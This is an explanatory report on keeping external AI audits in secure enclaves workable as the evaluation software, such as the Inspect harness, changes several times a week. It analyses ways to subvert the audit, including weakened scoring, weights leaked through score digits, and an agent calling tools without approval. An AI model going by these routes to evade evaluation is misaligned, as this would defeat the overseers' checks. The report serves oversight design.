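# Updating Audit Code in Secure Enclaves: Frequent AI Evaluation Changes and Slow Joint Approval

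## How an audit inside a secure enclave works

An external evaluation of an AI model is a test run by a regulator, a government institute, or a non-profit that works with them, rather than by the company that built the model. The model and the test questions have to be on the same computer. This is hard to arrange for commercial models because the developer owns the model, the evaluator owns the questions, and each has good reasons to keep its property private.

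The developer protects the weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them has the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and point out that theft of weights is increasingly a national security matter too. The evaluator protects the questions. Once the developer has these, they can end up in the next model's training data, on purpose or by accident, and a good score may then only mean that the model was trained on the questions. Questions about hacking or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, which arises when what each party wants to keep private overlaps with what the other needs to learn. The developer will want to know what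 any outside code does before that code touches the weights.

Without special hardware, either the developer has to reveal the model's weights or the evaluator has to reveal the test questions. Usually the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's ordinary interface, where they arrive as plain text, and relies on a promise that nobody will keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. They also cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models.

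An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without being detected. It allows a model to be tested without the developer showing the evaluator its weights or the evaluator showing the developer its questions. The developer sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the questions, and a program inside runs the model on the questions and releases only the result. Both sides depend completely on that program.

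### From launch to result

Once a regulator and a developer have agreed on a test program, one of them starts an enclave on a suitable server, typically a rented one whose processor has a feature such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The enclave runs an image, a software package containing a stripped-down operating system and the harness, the program that loads the model, runs the tests, scores the answers and releases the results. As the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, the party that launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other privilege over the other party.

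While the image loads, the hardware computes its measurement. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that a mathematical function derives from a file, and changing one character of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint. Each layer of software hashes the next before it hands over control, so the measurement covers the whole stack. But it covers the stack as loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins: an administrator could log in and change the code after the hash had gone out. Enclave images therefore leave out remote login, keyboard and screen, and restrict outgoing connections. (The authors also speculate that a model which tampered with its own harness would cause a hash mismatch and halt the machine. With hashes computed at loading, that would take a further check during the run, and they describe none.)

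Attestation lets people outside the enclave trust the measurement. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip then signs a report that contains the measurement. The report should also include a random number that the checking party has just supplied, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new, and a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Only this enclave can decrypt what the checking party encrypts with that public key.

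Each party then checks the signature and compares the reported measurement with the value it has approved. The party also needs to know which software that value identifies, and the usual way to establish this is a reproducible build. The source code is public, and anyone who compiles it gets a bit-for-bit identical image and therefore the same measurement. Without a reproducible build, a party can tell that the enclave runs some fixed program but not which one. The allowlist is the list of measurements that both sides accept for an audit.

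The weights are sent in encrypted form, as is the test content, which consists of the prompts, tasks, answer keys and grading instructions that the harness reads. Each owner releases its decryption key only after the enclave's measurement matches that of the approved image, and encrypts the key with the enclave's public key before sending it. If a single byte of the image differs from the approved version, the measurements don't match and the owners don't send their keys. This check makes the approval effective, since reviewing the code would protect nobody if the weights could be released to an enclave running different code.

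The harness then runs the test. The enclave sends out the result with a signed statement of what produced it, then shuts down.

The parties still have to trust the chip maker, because the lowest layers of a processor's firmware are closed. They also have to assume that the chip maker and the cloud company do not collude. Researchers have broken particular enclave designs through side channels and by manipulating memory addressing.

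### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge turned these steps into a full protocol and built a prototype (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The protocol involves a model developer, an auditor who writes the test, a regulator, and members of the public who later use the model. The chip measures the enclave's open-source base image. The auditor's code and dataset arrive later, encrypted, and software already inside the enclave hashes them and adds the hash to the attestation.

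The protocol consists of separate enclave programs. In an optional preparation program, the developer loads the full model and the enclave quantizes it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision so that it takes less memory. An attestation binds the hash of the full model to the hash of the quantized one, so anyone who later sees an audit of the quantized model can check that it came from the full one. The attestation does not show how similarly the two models behave.

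The audit begins when a fresh enclave starts and publishes its attestation and public key. After each checks these, the developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted audit code and data. The enclave runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, so that malicious code from either side cannot interfere with the enclave's logic. The audit code returns one aggregate result, which the enclave publishes with an attestation to a transparency log, a public record where anyone can look up the audit.

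According to the paper's text, the attestation binds the model's hash and the audit's hash to the result. In the appendix's pseudocode, however, the enclave passes only the two hashes to the signing function and publishes the result alongside the signature. This is probably a mistake in the listing. An engineer who copied it would get a signature proving that a given test was run on a given model, but the score would be unsigned.

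The final program serves the public. Its enclave fetches the earlier attestations, loads the model, and aborts if the model's hash does not match that of the audited model. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. That score comes from a specific version of the test, so if the auditor later corrects the test, answers already sent still carry the score from the old version.

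The prototype ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 4-bit precision on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages that may draw out toxic replies). They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a graphics chip running the model at 16-bit precision.

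| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | XSum similarity score | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 0.49 | 1.7% |
| Graphics chip, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 0.58 | 2.6% |

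The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of inference on a graphics chip, is for an ordinary 4-core processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip and a little over twice as much as the same cores without an enclave. The enclave seems to have had little effect on the scores. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the results for the three processor setups are hard to tell apart. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the graphics chip's better results to precision and context length. The high cost is also largely due to the hardware they chose. Some graphics chips already support enclaves, and Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5% for one of them, NVIDIA's H100.

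In the first step of the paper's overview diagram, the auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and dataset before anything loads. This step matters more than the prices to anyone who has to keep such a system running. The developer has no part in it, because the design assumes that auditors share their code and data only with regulators. For protection, the developer relies on the public base image, the sandbox, and the rule that only a single aggregate result comes out, though the protocol as printed sets no limit on that result's size.

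Neither the protocols nor the appendix describes how to change the audit code after it has been agreed. Schnabl and colleagues write that participants compare the enclave's measurement with "known trusted images", and that measuring the base image allows an image to be revoked if someone discovers a vulnerability. They don't describe who keeps the list of trusted images or how a new one is added. They also hash the audit code and dataset together, so correcting a typo in a question changes the hash just as rewriting a scoring rule does. This makes the hash a poor basis for deciding which changes need joint approval. None of this is a fault in a feasibility study, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge leaving out details such as key rotation, but the design only covers an audit that happens once.

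### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, a software framework for computing on data without handing it over, tested this kind of audit with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test, which was deliberately tiny, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The "secret" model was GPT-2, an old public model standing in for Anthropic's own, and the "secret" questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. Each side also provided a mock version of its asset, with invented contents in the same format, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real asset. The researcher submitted the code along with policies on how the enclave might use the assets. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and policies, checked the enclave's attestation and signed.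 The enclave, on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, then ran the computation and shut down.

Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which 1 minute and 11 seconds were spent moving the assets, running the code and returning the results. People spent the other 96% or so talking and reading. Everyone was on one call, the model was public, so nobody needed to hide its architecture, and the code did nothing beyond running the model. A realistic audit is unlikely to be faster. The paper suggests that future research look for ways to avoid the half-hour of governance.

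In August 2026, two evaluators used the same software to test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind announced the work in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts on harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

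In the process described in the technical report by Trask and colleagues, the developer uploads the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the code that runs the test. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets if a checking tool confirms that the hidden passages call only functions from a fixed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side then reads the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved.

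The pilot fell somewhat short of this. Gemini's code relies on proprietary components, and replacing them with open ones took more engineering than the project could manage, so the evaluator could not inspect all of the code and the tool could not confirm the rest. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same measurement, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation, so Google was part of the proof as well as the developer under test and the owner of the cloud. This weakens a security argument that relies on the cloud company having no reason to cheat. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement increases the trust placed in Google.

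According to the report, AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's responses and graded them outside the enclave. The enclave's measurements therefore did not cover any grading guide they used, and AVERI could have revised it at any time without changing an approved hash.

The report publishes no score for Gemini and no duration for any step, so its speed can't be compared with the 28 minutes of 2024. It found that the arrangement worked for a model whose owner really wanted to protect it. According to the report, the main obstacle is no longer computing cost but the human work of legal agreements and code review.

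### What an update can do

In both pilots the parties approved their code, ran it and closed the enclave, and neither account mentions a second version. Recurring audits will need one. For example, an evaluator might notice that the harness marks an answer wrong whenever the model puts a full stop after the letter. Even a one-line fix gives the image a completely different measurement, so the developer's check fails and the key to the weights is not released. This is the intended behaviour, because nobody can tell from a hash whether a change fixes a bug or adds a back door. Somebody has to read the change and approve it. OpenMined's post lists a related problem among the practical ones it has met over the years, which is what happens when organisations update their software at different times and still want to work together, but does not discuss it further.

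Anyone who can update the audit code without real scrutiny controls the audit, and the attestation will still look valid because the chip signs the hash of whatever it loads. A developer with that power could weaken the test subtly. In the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues, the model scored 51.4% on MMLU when answers the program couldn't parse counted as wrong, and 57.4% when they were excluded. Either choice is defensible, and changing about one line of code would switch between them. The same prototype skips prompts that exceed the context window and cuts off MMLU and ToxicChat answers after 256 tokens. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a shorter limit could cut off an answer before its harmful part, and the developer could describe the change as a cost saving.

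Bucknall and colleagues note a tension between making a model that sells and making one that does well in audits, which tempts developers to show auditors one version and sell another. An enclave that hashes the weights makes this swap much harder to hide, so changing the test becomes the easier option.

The regulator's code runs next to the decrypted weights, so an update could add a few lines that copy them out. The direct way would be an outgoing network connection, which reviewers will look for. Other routes depend on how much output the harness may release. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision takes up about 4 gigabytes, so if each run released a ten-byte score, copying the model out would take some 400 million runs. A "debugging log" that returned megabytes per run would reduce this to thousands or fewer. This could happen without the regulator intending it, through one bribed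 employee or one intruder in its build system. Likewise, a developer's update to the code that runs the model could send the secret questions back to the developer.

Reviewing the first version protects against all this only until the program changes. If either side can replace the program alone, the other side's review doesn't cover the new code. If both have to approve every new hash, even the one-line fix for the full stop needs approval from two institutions, and how they divide that work depends on the rules for who must sign.

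## How often evaluations change and how much review that demands

Real evaluation software has needed fixes much like the one for the full stop. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute at the time of the 2024 pilot) publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations that would be the harness in an enclave audit. On 16 August 2026 the institute corrected how Inspect reads multiple-choice answers, because it had treated a list with an extra comma, such as "A, B, and C", as no answer. Five days later the institute made the same fix for a single letter followed by a comma. On 16 September it fixed the reading of letters in bold or mathematical markup, which Inspect had marked wrong. Inspect therefore needed three fixes to how it reads answers within a month, and each would need joint approval in an enclave audit.

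### Counting the releases

The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists the date and contents of every version of Inspect. The institute published 44 versions from 1 July to 31 October 2026, or 2.5 a week: 8 in July, 10 in August, 12 in September and 14 in October. Over the 39 weeks from 1 February, it published 117 versions, or three a week.

Calling the releases "weekly" therefore understates their frequency. The four months from July overlap 18 calendar weeks, only one of which had no release. Thirteen of the weeks had at least two releases, and five of those had four or five. The institute published three versions on 11 August alone.

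There can be a lot to review after a quiet period. The longest gap between versions, 13 days in early September, ended with a version whose changelog has close to 90 entries. Eleven of the 44 versions have only one or two entries. The only entry for the 12 October version is "Internal improvements", which doesn't identify what changed.

### What the releases contain

Since 12 October the institute has grouped the entries for each version under fixed headings. The nine versions up to 31 October have 123 entries: 88 bug fixes, 29 new features, 5 performance improvements and 1 withdrawal of an earlier change. A regulator would want to know other things, such as whether a change affects security or the test data, so the table sorts the same entries that way. The split of the bug fixes is based on one-line descriptions, so those figures are approximate.

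| Kind of change | Entries, 12–31 October | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 29 | Support for Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| Security fix or tighter permission | about 11 | Inspect no longer unpacks archives controlled by the tested agent on the host machine |
| Loading of test data | 2 | Inspect rejects blank answer options, which used to shift the letters of the other options |
| Mark given to an unchanged answer | 0 | None |
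| Other bug fix | about 75 | Inspect no longer repeats the task prompt when it shortens a long conversation |
| Performance | 5 | Log uploads send only the newly written samples |
| Withdrawal of an earlier change | 1 | Removal of a package added eight days before |

The zero for marks is due to the dates that happened to be covered. Over the whole four months, about 20 entries changed the mark that Inspect gives to an unchanged answer, spread over ten of the 44 versions. Until 8 August, the scorer for exact matches compared answers as unordered sets of words, so "world hello" counted as an exact match for "hello world". Until 2 September, an answer counted as correct if the grading model gave its verdict as "CI", where C stands for correct and I for incorrect. Until 6 October, two scorers gave full marks whenever clean-up left the expected answer empty.

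For three of those ten versions, the institute explicitly warned that existing scores may change, and it labelled a change in a fourth as breaking. Readers have to work out for themselves how the others affect scores. The institute gave a similar warning on 9 October about a change outside the scorers, which altered the order of text and images in some prompts.

Security fixes can be very short. One of the 11 August versions has two entries, and one of them fixes a flaw in the scorer for mathematical answers that let text written by the model run as Python code on the evaluator's machine. This flaw endangers the evaluator's computer in an ordinary evaluation, and in an enclave it would also endanger the weights and the questions.

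A short description can also hide what a version does. Inspect can let a tested agent in a closed-off sandbox call tools that run outside it. On 2 September the institute closed a gap that let an agent call these tools without the required approval. The new check also blocked some legitimate calls, where the agent knew a tool by a different name, and on 17 September the institute published a one-entry version to stop that. Only the entry of 25 September, which restored the check, mentions that the 17 September version had run such calls anyway, as a stopgap. A regulator that approved the 17 September version based on its description would have unknowingly given up a security control. I think this is the best evidence in the changelog that reviewers have to read the code.

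### The tests change too

Inspect is a harness, and its tests come from elsewhere, for instance from Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) is dated 25 September, and its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) is dated 23 November. If the maintainers skipped no numbers, that is eight minor versions in 59 days, about one a week. The pace seems to have risen, since depscope's *inspect-evals*, an entry in a third-party package index, puts the library at 0.10.1 around the beginning of May, which implies about one minor version every 12 days between then and 0.22.0.

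Minor versions are the wrong thing to count if the concern is scores. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the middle number goes up when the maintainers add something, such as a new evaluation. A repair to a scorer or to the loading of a dataset raises only the last number. For an audit already under way this is close to backwards, because a new evaluation leaves the approved ones alone while a scorer repair changes their results. The weekly figure leaves out any such repair releases, so the real rate may be higher. (Each evaluation also has its own version number, for comparing scores.)

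The harness and the tests can't always be updated separately. Inspect Evals 0.30.0 requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, a version from 25 October. A regulator that runs an older Inspect and wants one repaired test from the new library also has to adopt the newer harness, including every change made between the two Inspect versions.

Outside packages add to this. Inspect Evals 0.30.0 depends directly on 15 packages but fixes the exact version of only one, so two builds of the same release, a week apart, can contain different code and have different measurements. The usual remedy is a lock file, which records the exact version of everything in the image, but then every change to the lock file is an update that somebody has to review. Outside packages can also force a release. One Inspect version of 22 September has a single entry, which fixes requests that failed with newer versions of Anthropic's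 client library. Meridian Labs (2026), which publishes a companion tool for scanning evaluation transcripts, released a version on 5 May to match a change made to Inspect two days earlier.

### Does an audit need every release?

Roughly 20 of the 123 October entries concern one commercial provider's interface or the viewer for reading logs. An enclave that runs the model locally needs neither, so a harness stripped down for audits would avoid those changes. This is the main reason to treat 2.5 a week as an upper estimate of what Inspect alone requires.

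Users also don't have to install each version as it appears. According to pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026), the most downloaded version of Inspect in a quarter ending in August was 0.3.207, released on 16 April, with 6.2% of downloads. These figures include automated traffic, so one organisation's build system could account for much of that share, but at least one user was evidently content to stay on an old version.

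A regulator that stays on an old version also keeps its faults. Version 0.3.207 predates all three fixes to how multiple-choice answers are read, as well as the fix for model output that could run as code. A regulator can put off most updates, but it will want some of them quickly, and someone has to review the updates to know which.

### The time and people available

Audits proceed much more slowly than the software changes. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations. At its July to October pace, Inspect would go through about ten versions in those four weeks. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028, and at the same pace Inspect would go through about 130 versions between audits.

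Within a single audit, it makes sense to choose one version of the harness at the start and keep it unless a fault turns up. The review then happens before testing begins, but if the access period has already started, time spent reading the harness reduces the time left to test the model.

Since September 2026, developers have also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of arriving for one test. An embedded evaluator doesn't have to wait for access and can ask the author of a change about its purpose the day it is written. But this adds review hours only if it adds people. It also covers at most one institution's half of the approval, since the developer still has to read whatever the regulator changes.

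Inspect Evals suggests that reviewers are scarce even among specialists. Its package page names the UK AI Security Institute as author, but Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains it. The maintainers now accept code changes only from contributors they have approved in advance, though others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them. The page gives no reason for the restriction, but it is probably because proposals arrived faster than the maintainers could check them. A regulator's reviewer would start with much less knowledge of the code than the maintainers, who know it best.

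### A worked backlog

There is no good figure for how long a joint review of a real update takes, and neither pilot gives one. Suppose one institution needs 12 hours to read the change, rebuild the image, check the measurement, run some tests and record its decision, and that it has 25 reviewer hours a week, a bit over half of one full-time post.

If four updates arrive each week, they need 48 hours of review, and the backlog grows by 23 hours a week. After 12 weeks, the reviewers have finished 25 of the 48 updates, and the other 23 need 276 hours, or about 11 weeks of work. If the reviewers work through the queue in order, an update that arrives then will wait about 11 weeks, during which about 44 newer ones will arrive.

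Four a week is somewhat above what the changelogs show, so the table gives other rates as well.

| Updates a week | Hours needed a week | Growth of backlog a week | Backlog after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | none | none |
| 2.5 (Inspect alone, July to October) | 30 | 5 hours | 60 hours, or 2.4 weeks of work |
| 3.5 (Inspect and Inspect Evals) | 42 | 17 hours | 204 hours, or 8.2 weeks of work |
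| 4 | 48 | 23 hours | 276 hours, or 11 weeks of work |

With 25 hours a week for review and 12 hours needed per update, reviewers can handle just over two updates a week. At a higher rate, the backlog keeps growing. Reviewers who have to keep up with four a week have about six hours for each, half of what they need, and outsiders can't see the problem because the signatures still arrive on time.

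Reviewers could give the full review to fewer updates and spend one hour on each of the rest, checking that they are as minor as they look. If *f* is the share that gets the full review, the weekly hours are 4 × (12*f* + 1 − *f*). This stays within 25 as long as *f* is below about 0.48, so slightly under half of the updates can have the full 12 hours. Ten of Inspect's 44 versions changed how it marks answers, which would fit comfortably if that were the only reason for a full review. But the large versions mix scoring changes, security fixes and trivial changes, and two of the smallest were the fix for model output running as code and the stopgap of 17 September, so sorting by size would have sent both to the one-hour check.

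Hiring is the simplest remedy in principle. The missing 23 hours a week amount to a little over half a full-time post, which costs little compared with a frontier model. But the new reviewer has to work for whichever side has less review capacity. If the developer can review ten updates a week and the regulator two, only two can get joint approval. The reviewer also has to be able to read this kind of code, and both sides have to trust them with it, which probably narrows the field more than the salary does.

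The third option is to review in batches, letting updates collect for four weeks and then reviewing the difference between the last approved version and the newest one. Work that is the same for any review, such as rebuilding the image and arranging the signatures, is then done once per batch instead of once per update. If this fixed work takes *s* of the 12 hours per review, a batch of 16 updates takes *s* + 16 × (12 − *s*) hours, and 100 hours are available in four weeks. Batching alone is therefore enough only if *s* is at least 6.1 hours, or about half of each review.

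Batching also saves some reading. A reviewer who compares only the first and last versions never sees the package that Inspect added on 6 October and removed on 14 October. Such reversals are rare, with one among the 123 entries, but successive repairs to the same code, like those for the commas, also appear as a single change. But batching delays approval. An update waits up to four weeks for its batch to close, and if the review fills the next four weeks, the update is approved after four to eight weeks. This is slow, but the delay doesn't keep growing as it does in the queue above.

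Each remedy can be more modest if they are combined. Suppose a batch requires a fixed 4 hours of work, a full review adds 8 hours of reading per update, and half of the 16 updates in a four-week batch need only the one-hour check. The batch takes 4 + 64 + 8 = 76 hours, which leaves 24 hours of review time in the four weeks for a fix that can't wait for the next batch.

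## Deciding which changes need joint approval

Hiring, batching and one-hour checks leave every update in the same queue. The main way to shorten the queue is to keep the harness small and stable and let the regulator change test content under lighter rules. Both institutions still need to fully review changes to the harness, but not corrections to questions.

### Loading the test after launch

For this to work, the enclave has to receive the test separately from the software that runs it, as in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. They separated the two because the enclaves have no permanent storage and can need several times as much memory as the image takes up, so large files such as weights and datasets have to arrive after launch.

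The chip measures only the base image, which contains the sandbox and the code that releases results. Software in that image hashes each test when it arrives, and the chip signs the hash without checking it, so the hash is only as reliable as the base image.

In this protocol the developer sends the weights before the enclave has received the test, and so approves only the base image. The hash in the signed report identifies the test afterwards. A stricter design would put the public keys of the permitted signers into the base image, which would refuse any file without the right signatures. It could require signatures from both the developer and the regulator on scoring code, but only the regulator's on questions. It would also need a separate hash for each kind of file, because nobody can tell from the prototype's single hash whether the code or the data changed.

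Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), software for services that several organisations govern together on a group of enclaves, divides changes in a similar way. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* explains that changing the compiled program requires a formal proposal to register a new measurement, adding enclaves that run the new program and retiring the old ones. If only the application's scripts change, the members vote on the new scripts and the enclaves keep running. The measurement stays the same, so checking it alone doesn't show which scripts are in use.

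CCF makes a script easier to install, but the members still have to read it and vote on it. An audit enclave already starts fresh for each run, so replacing it takes little work. An audit therefore saves work only if the two sides also agree that some changes need fewer signatures or less reading.

Giving test updates a lighter review may save less time than it seems. Under the worked backlog's assumptions, Inspect (the harness) and Inspect Evals (the tests) together need 42 hours of review a week, but only 25 are available. If the weekly update to the tests needs only a one-hour check, the total falls to 31 hours. That is still too much, because most of the updates come from the harness, so the reviewers would also have to skip or put off one harness release in five. This should be feasible, since an enclave has no use for many of Inspect's changes. But the one-hour figure is optimistic,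 because updates to Inspect Evals often include scoring code, which needs more than a quick check.

### Classes of change

A change can leak a secret, alter the score, or both. The table sorts changes by what they could break and lists proposed approvers for each class. Neither pilot had to make these distinctions.

| Change | What it could break | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answer keys | The difficulty and subject of the test; an odd entry can trigger a fault in the harness | The regulator alone, within limits that both sides have agreed in advance |
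| Grading instructions | The mark for every answer, with no change to the questions | The regulator and an independent reader, within agreed limits |
| Scoring code | The mark, and the secrecy of the weights if the code hides data in a score | Both sides |
| Tools and network access | The isolation of the tested model, the weights and the questions | Both sides, every time |
| Harness | All of the above, since it handles the weights and the questions together | Both sides, with a full review |
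| Base image | The hashing, the sandbox and the limits on output, on which the lighter rules depend | Both sides, with a full review and a rebuild from source |

The developer's own code for running the model belongs with the harness, because it reads the regulator's questions.

A change's class should depend on what it can do, not on what its author calls it. Tasks for AI agents, for example, often come with set-up scripts, which are code even if they are stored in the same folder as the questions. The base image can enforce part of this by accepting prompts only as plain text in fixed fields and never executing them. An update that touches several classes should need the strictest approval among them. Otherwise, someone could add a new network permission to a batch of twenty corrected questions and avoid the stricter approval.

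Changes to grading instructions are the hardest to classify. When a language model grades the answers, its instructions are ordinary text, but they determine the marks just as scoring code does. They also have to stay secret, because a developer who knew which points earn a mark could train the model being tested to make them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar problem in public funding. An agency that uses a language model to help judge grant applications has to hide the scoring rubric so that applicants don't write to it, but applicants must still be able to contest the outcome. The paper proposes running the evaluation in an enclave and using attestation to keep it auditable. A hash can show that the agency used the same rubric for everyone, but somebody still has to read the rubric to judge whether it is fair.

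### Approving content that the developer may not read

The developer wants to know what an update contains before it runs beside the weights, but the regulator can't show the developer new questions without spoiling them. The 2024 trial with Anthropic did not test this, because its questions were public, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes.

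The two sides can reduce the problem by keeping secrets out of the code. An exact-match scorer reveals nothing about the questions, so the developer can read all of it, and only the data stays hidden. If some code has to be secret, the checking tool that Trask and colleagues describe can confirm that the hidden passages call only permitted functions. They argue that even proprietary code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays, which are public and can't reach a network. But the tool checks only which functions the code calls, so a hidden scorer made entirely of additions and multiplications could still write part of the weights into the last digits of a score.

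An AI system could read the content on the developer's behalf. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes audits of private material in which attestation ties the result to the code that ran the audit. Such readers make mistakes. In one of the paper's checks, a second AI tool concluded that the original assessment had wrongly reported parts of a software project as missing. Safety tests are awkward to give to an AI reader because many of the prompts are attempts to manipulate a language model.

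### Limiting what can leave the enclave

If the enclave can release only very little information, the developer has less need to read the content of each test. The developer can review that limit once, as part of the base image, and it then applies to every test run in the enclave.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank on AI policy, has designed an architecture that uses such controls. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, the enclave company that worked with Pour Demain on a demonstration. The evaluator can record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and change them to see how the answer changes. Access and exit controls restrict and monitor what gets out. The aim comes from Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box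 GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to look inside a model as well as at its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* appears to set out the same design. It combines enclave hardware, a standard interface for studying the model without seeing its raw weights, and a controlled exit that "bounds extraction risk".

Suppose, for example, that the base image limits its output to the number of correct answers out of 500. There are 501 possible values, so each run can release about 9 bits of information, compared with 80 bits for a free-form score of ten bytes. The 4-gigabyte model in the Cambridge prototype contains 32 billion bits, so a thief would need about 3.6 billion runs to copy it. If the regulator also wants to know which questions the model got wrong, perhaps to find a badly worded one, each run releases 500 bits and a thief would need only 64 million.

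The limit has to cover the total across all runs as well as each single run. An enclave that starts afresh each time has no record of earlier runs, so it can't track the total. The developer can, because it has to send the encrypted weights again for every run. The parties also have to set a limit for each recipient. In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, they choose whether one or both of them receive the result. A developer that receives output could use hidden code in the model software to smuggle out questions.

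Some secrets are small enough to leak even when the enclave's output is tightly limited. A model probably has well below 500 layers, so a dishonest scorer could report the number of layers in place of one score. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. The regulator might notice a score that makes no sense, but one of its employees, if bribed, would be expecting it.

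Access to the model's internals makes a tight limit much harder to keep. If the activations for one word at one layer are 6,000 two-byte numbers, exporting them takes 12 kilobytes, as much as 1,200 of the ten-byte scores. A developer that accepts unseen content for a test with one total score might reasonably refuse it for a study that exports activations.

Output limits also don't help if someone can get the data without using the exit. A run's duration can reveal information, which the parties could prevent by fixing the running time. A flaw in the enclave itself is worse, since an attacker who can read its memory needs no output. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the underlying enclave technology production-ready. The 2025 *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, is more cautious, saying that the technology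 has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds significant protection.

The part of the design built specifically for evaluations is also new and, according to the abstract, still needs implementation and testing. By June 2026 Pour Demain had demonstrated a version of the access controls, with an overhead of 33–38% for running in an enclave with the tools for looking inside the model attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute most of this overhead to a slower way of running the model that the tools require, and think better software could avoid some of it.

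Even a perfect limit protects only the weights. It doesn't protect the developer from an unfair test, because a badly written question produces the same kind of output as a good one. The regulator can offer some protection later by disclosing questions once it retires them, and the hash in the signed report then proves that it used them. The regulator should add a random value to the question file before hashing it, because otherwise the developer could check guesses about a short file against the published hash.

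### The CrowdStrike failure

The July 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a widely used security product, is an example of how lighter rules for content can fail. The sensor includes a driver that runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can bring down the whole machine. CrowdStrike puts each new release of the sensor through Microsoft's certification programme. Between releases, it sends the sensor small files of rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), these files are "configuration data" rather than code, and they let the company respond to new threats without changing the driver.

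On 19 July one of these files crashed millions of Windows machines, as Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports, and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare. (The often-quoted figure of 8.5 million machines does not appear in CrowdStrike's analysis.)

The underlying fault had been in the sensor since February. Version 7.11 introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed, because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The rules CrowdStrike sent out in March and April had the same wildcard (The Hacker News, 2024). The July file was the first to contain a real condition in that field. CrowdStrike's checking program passed it because that program was also written for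 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

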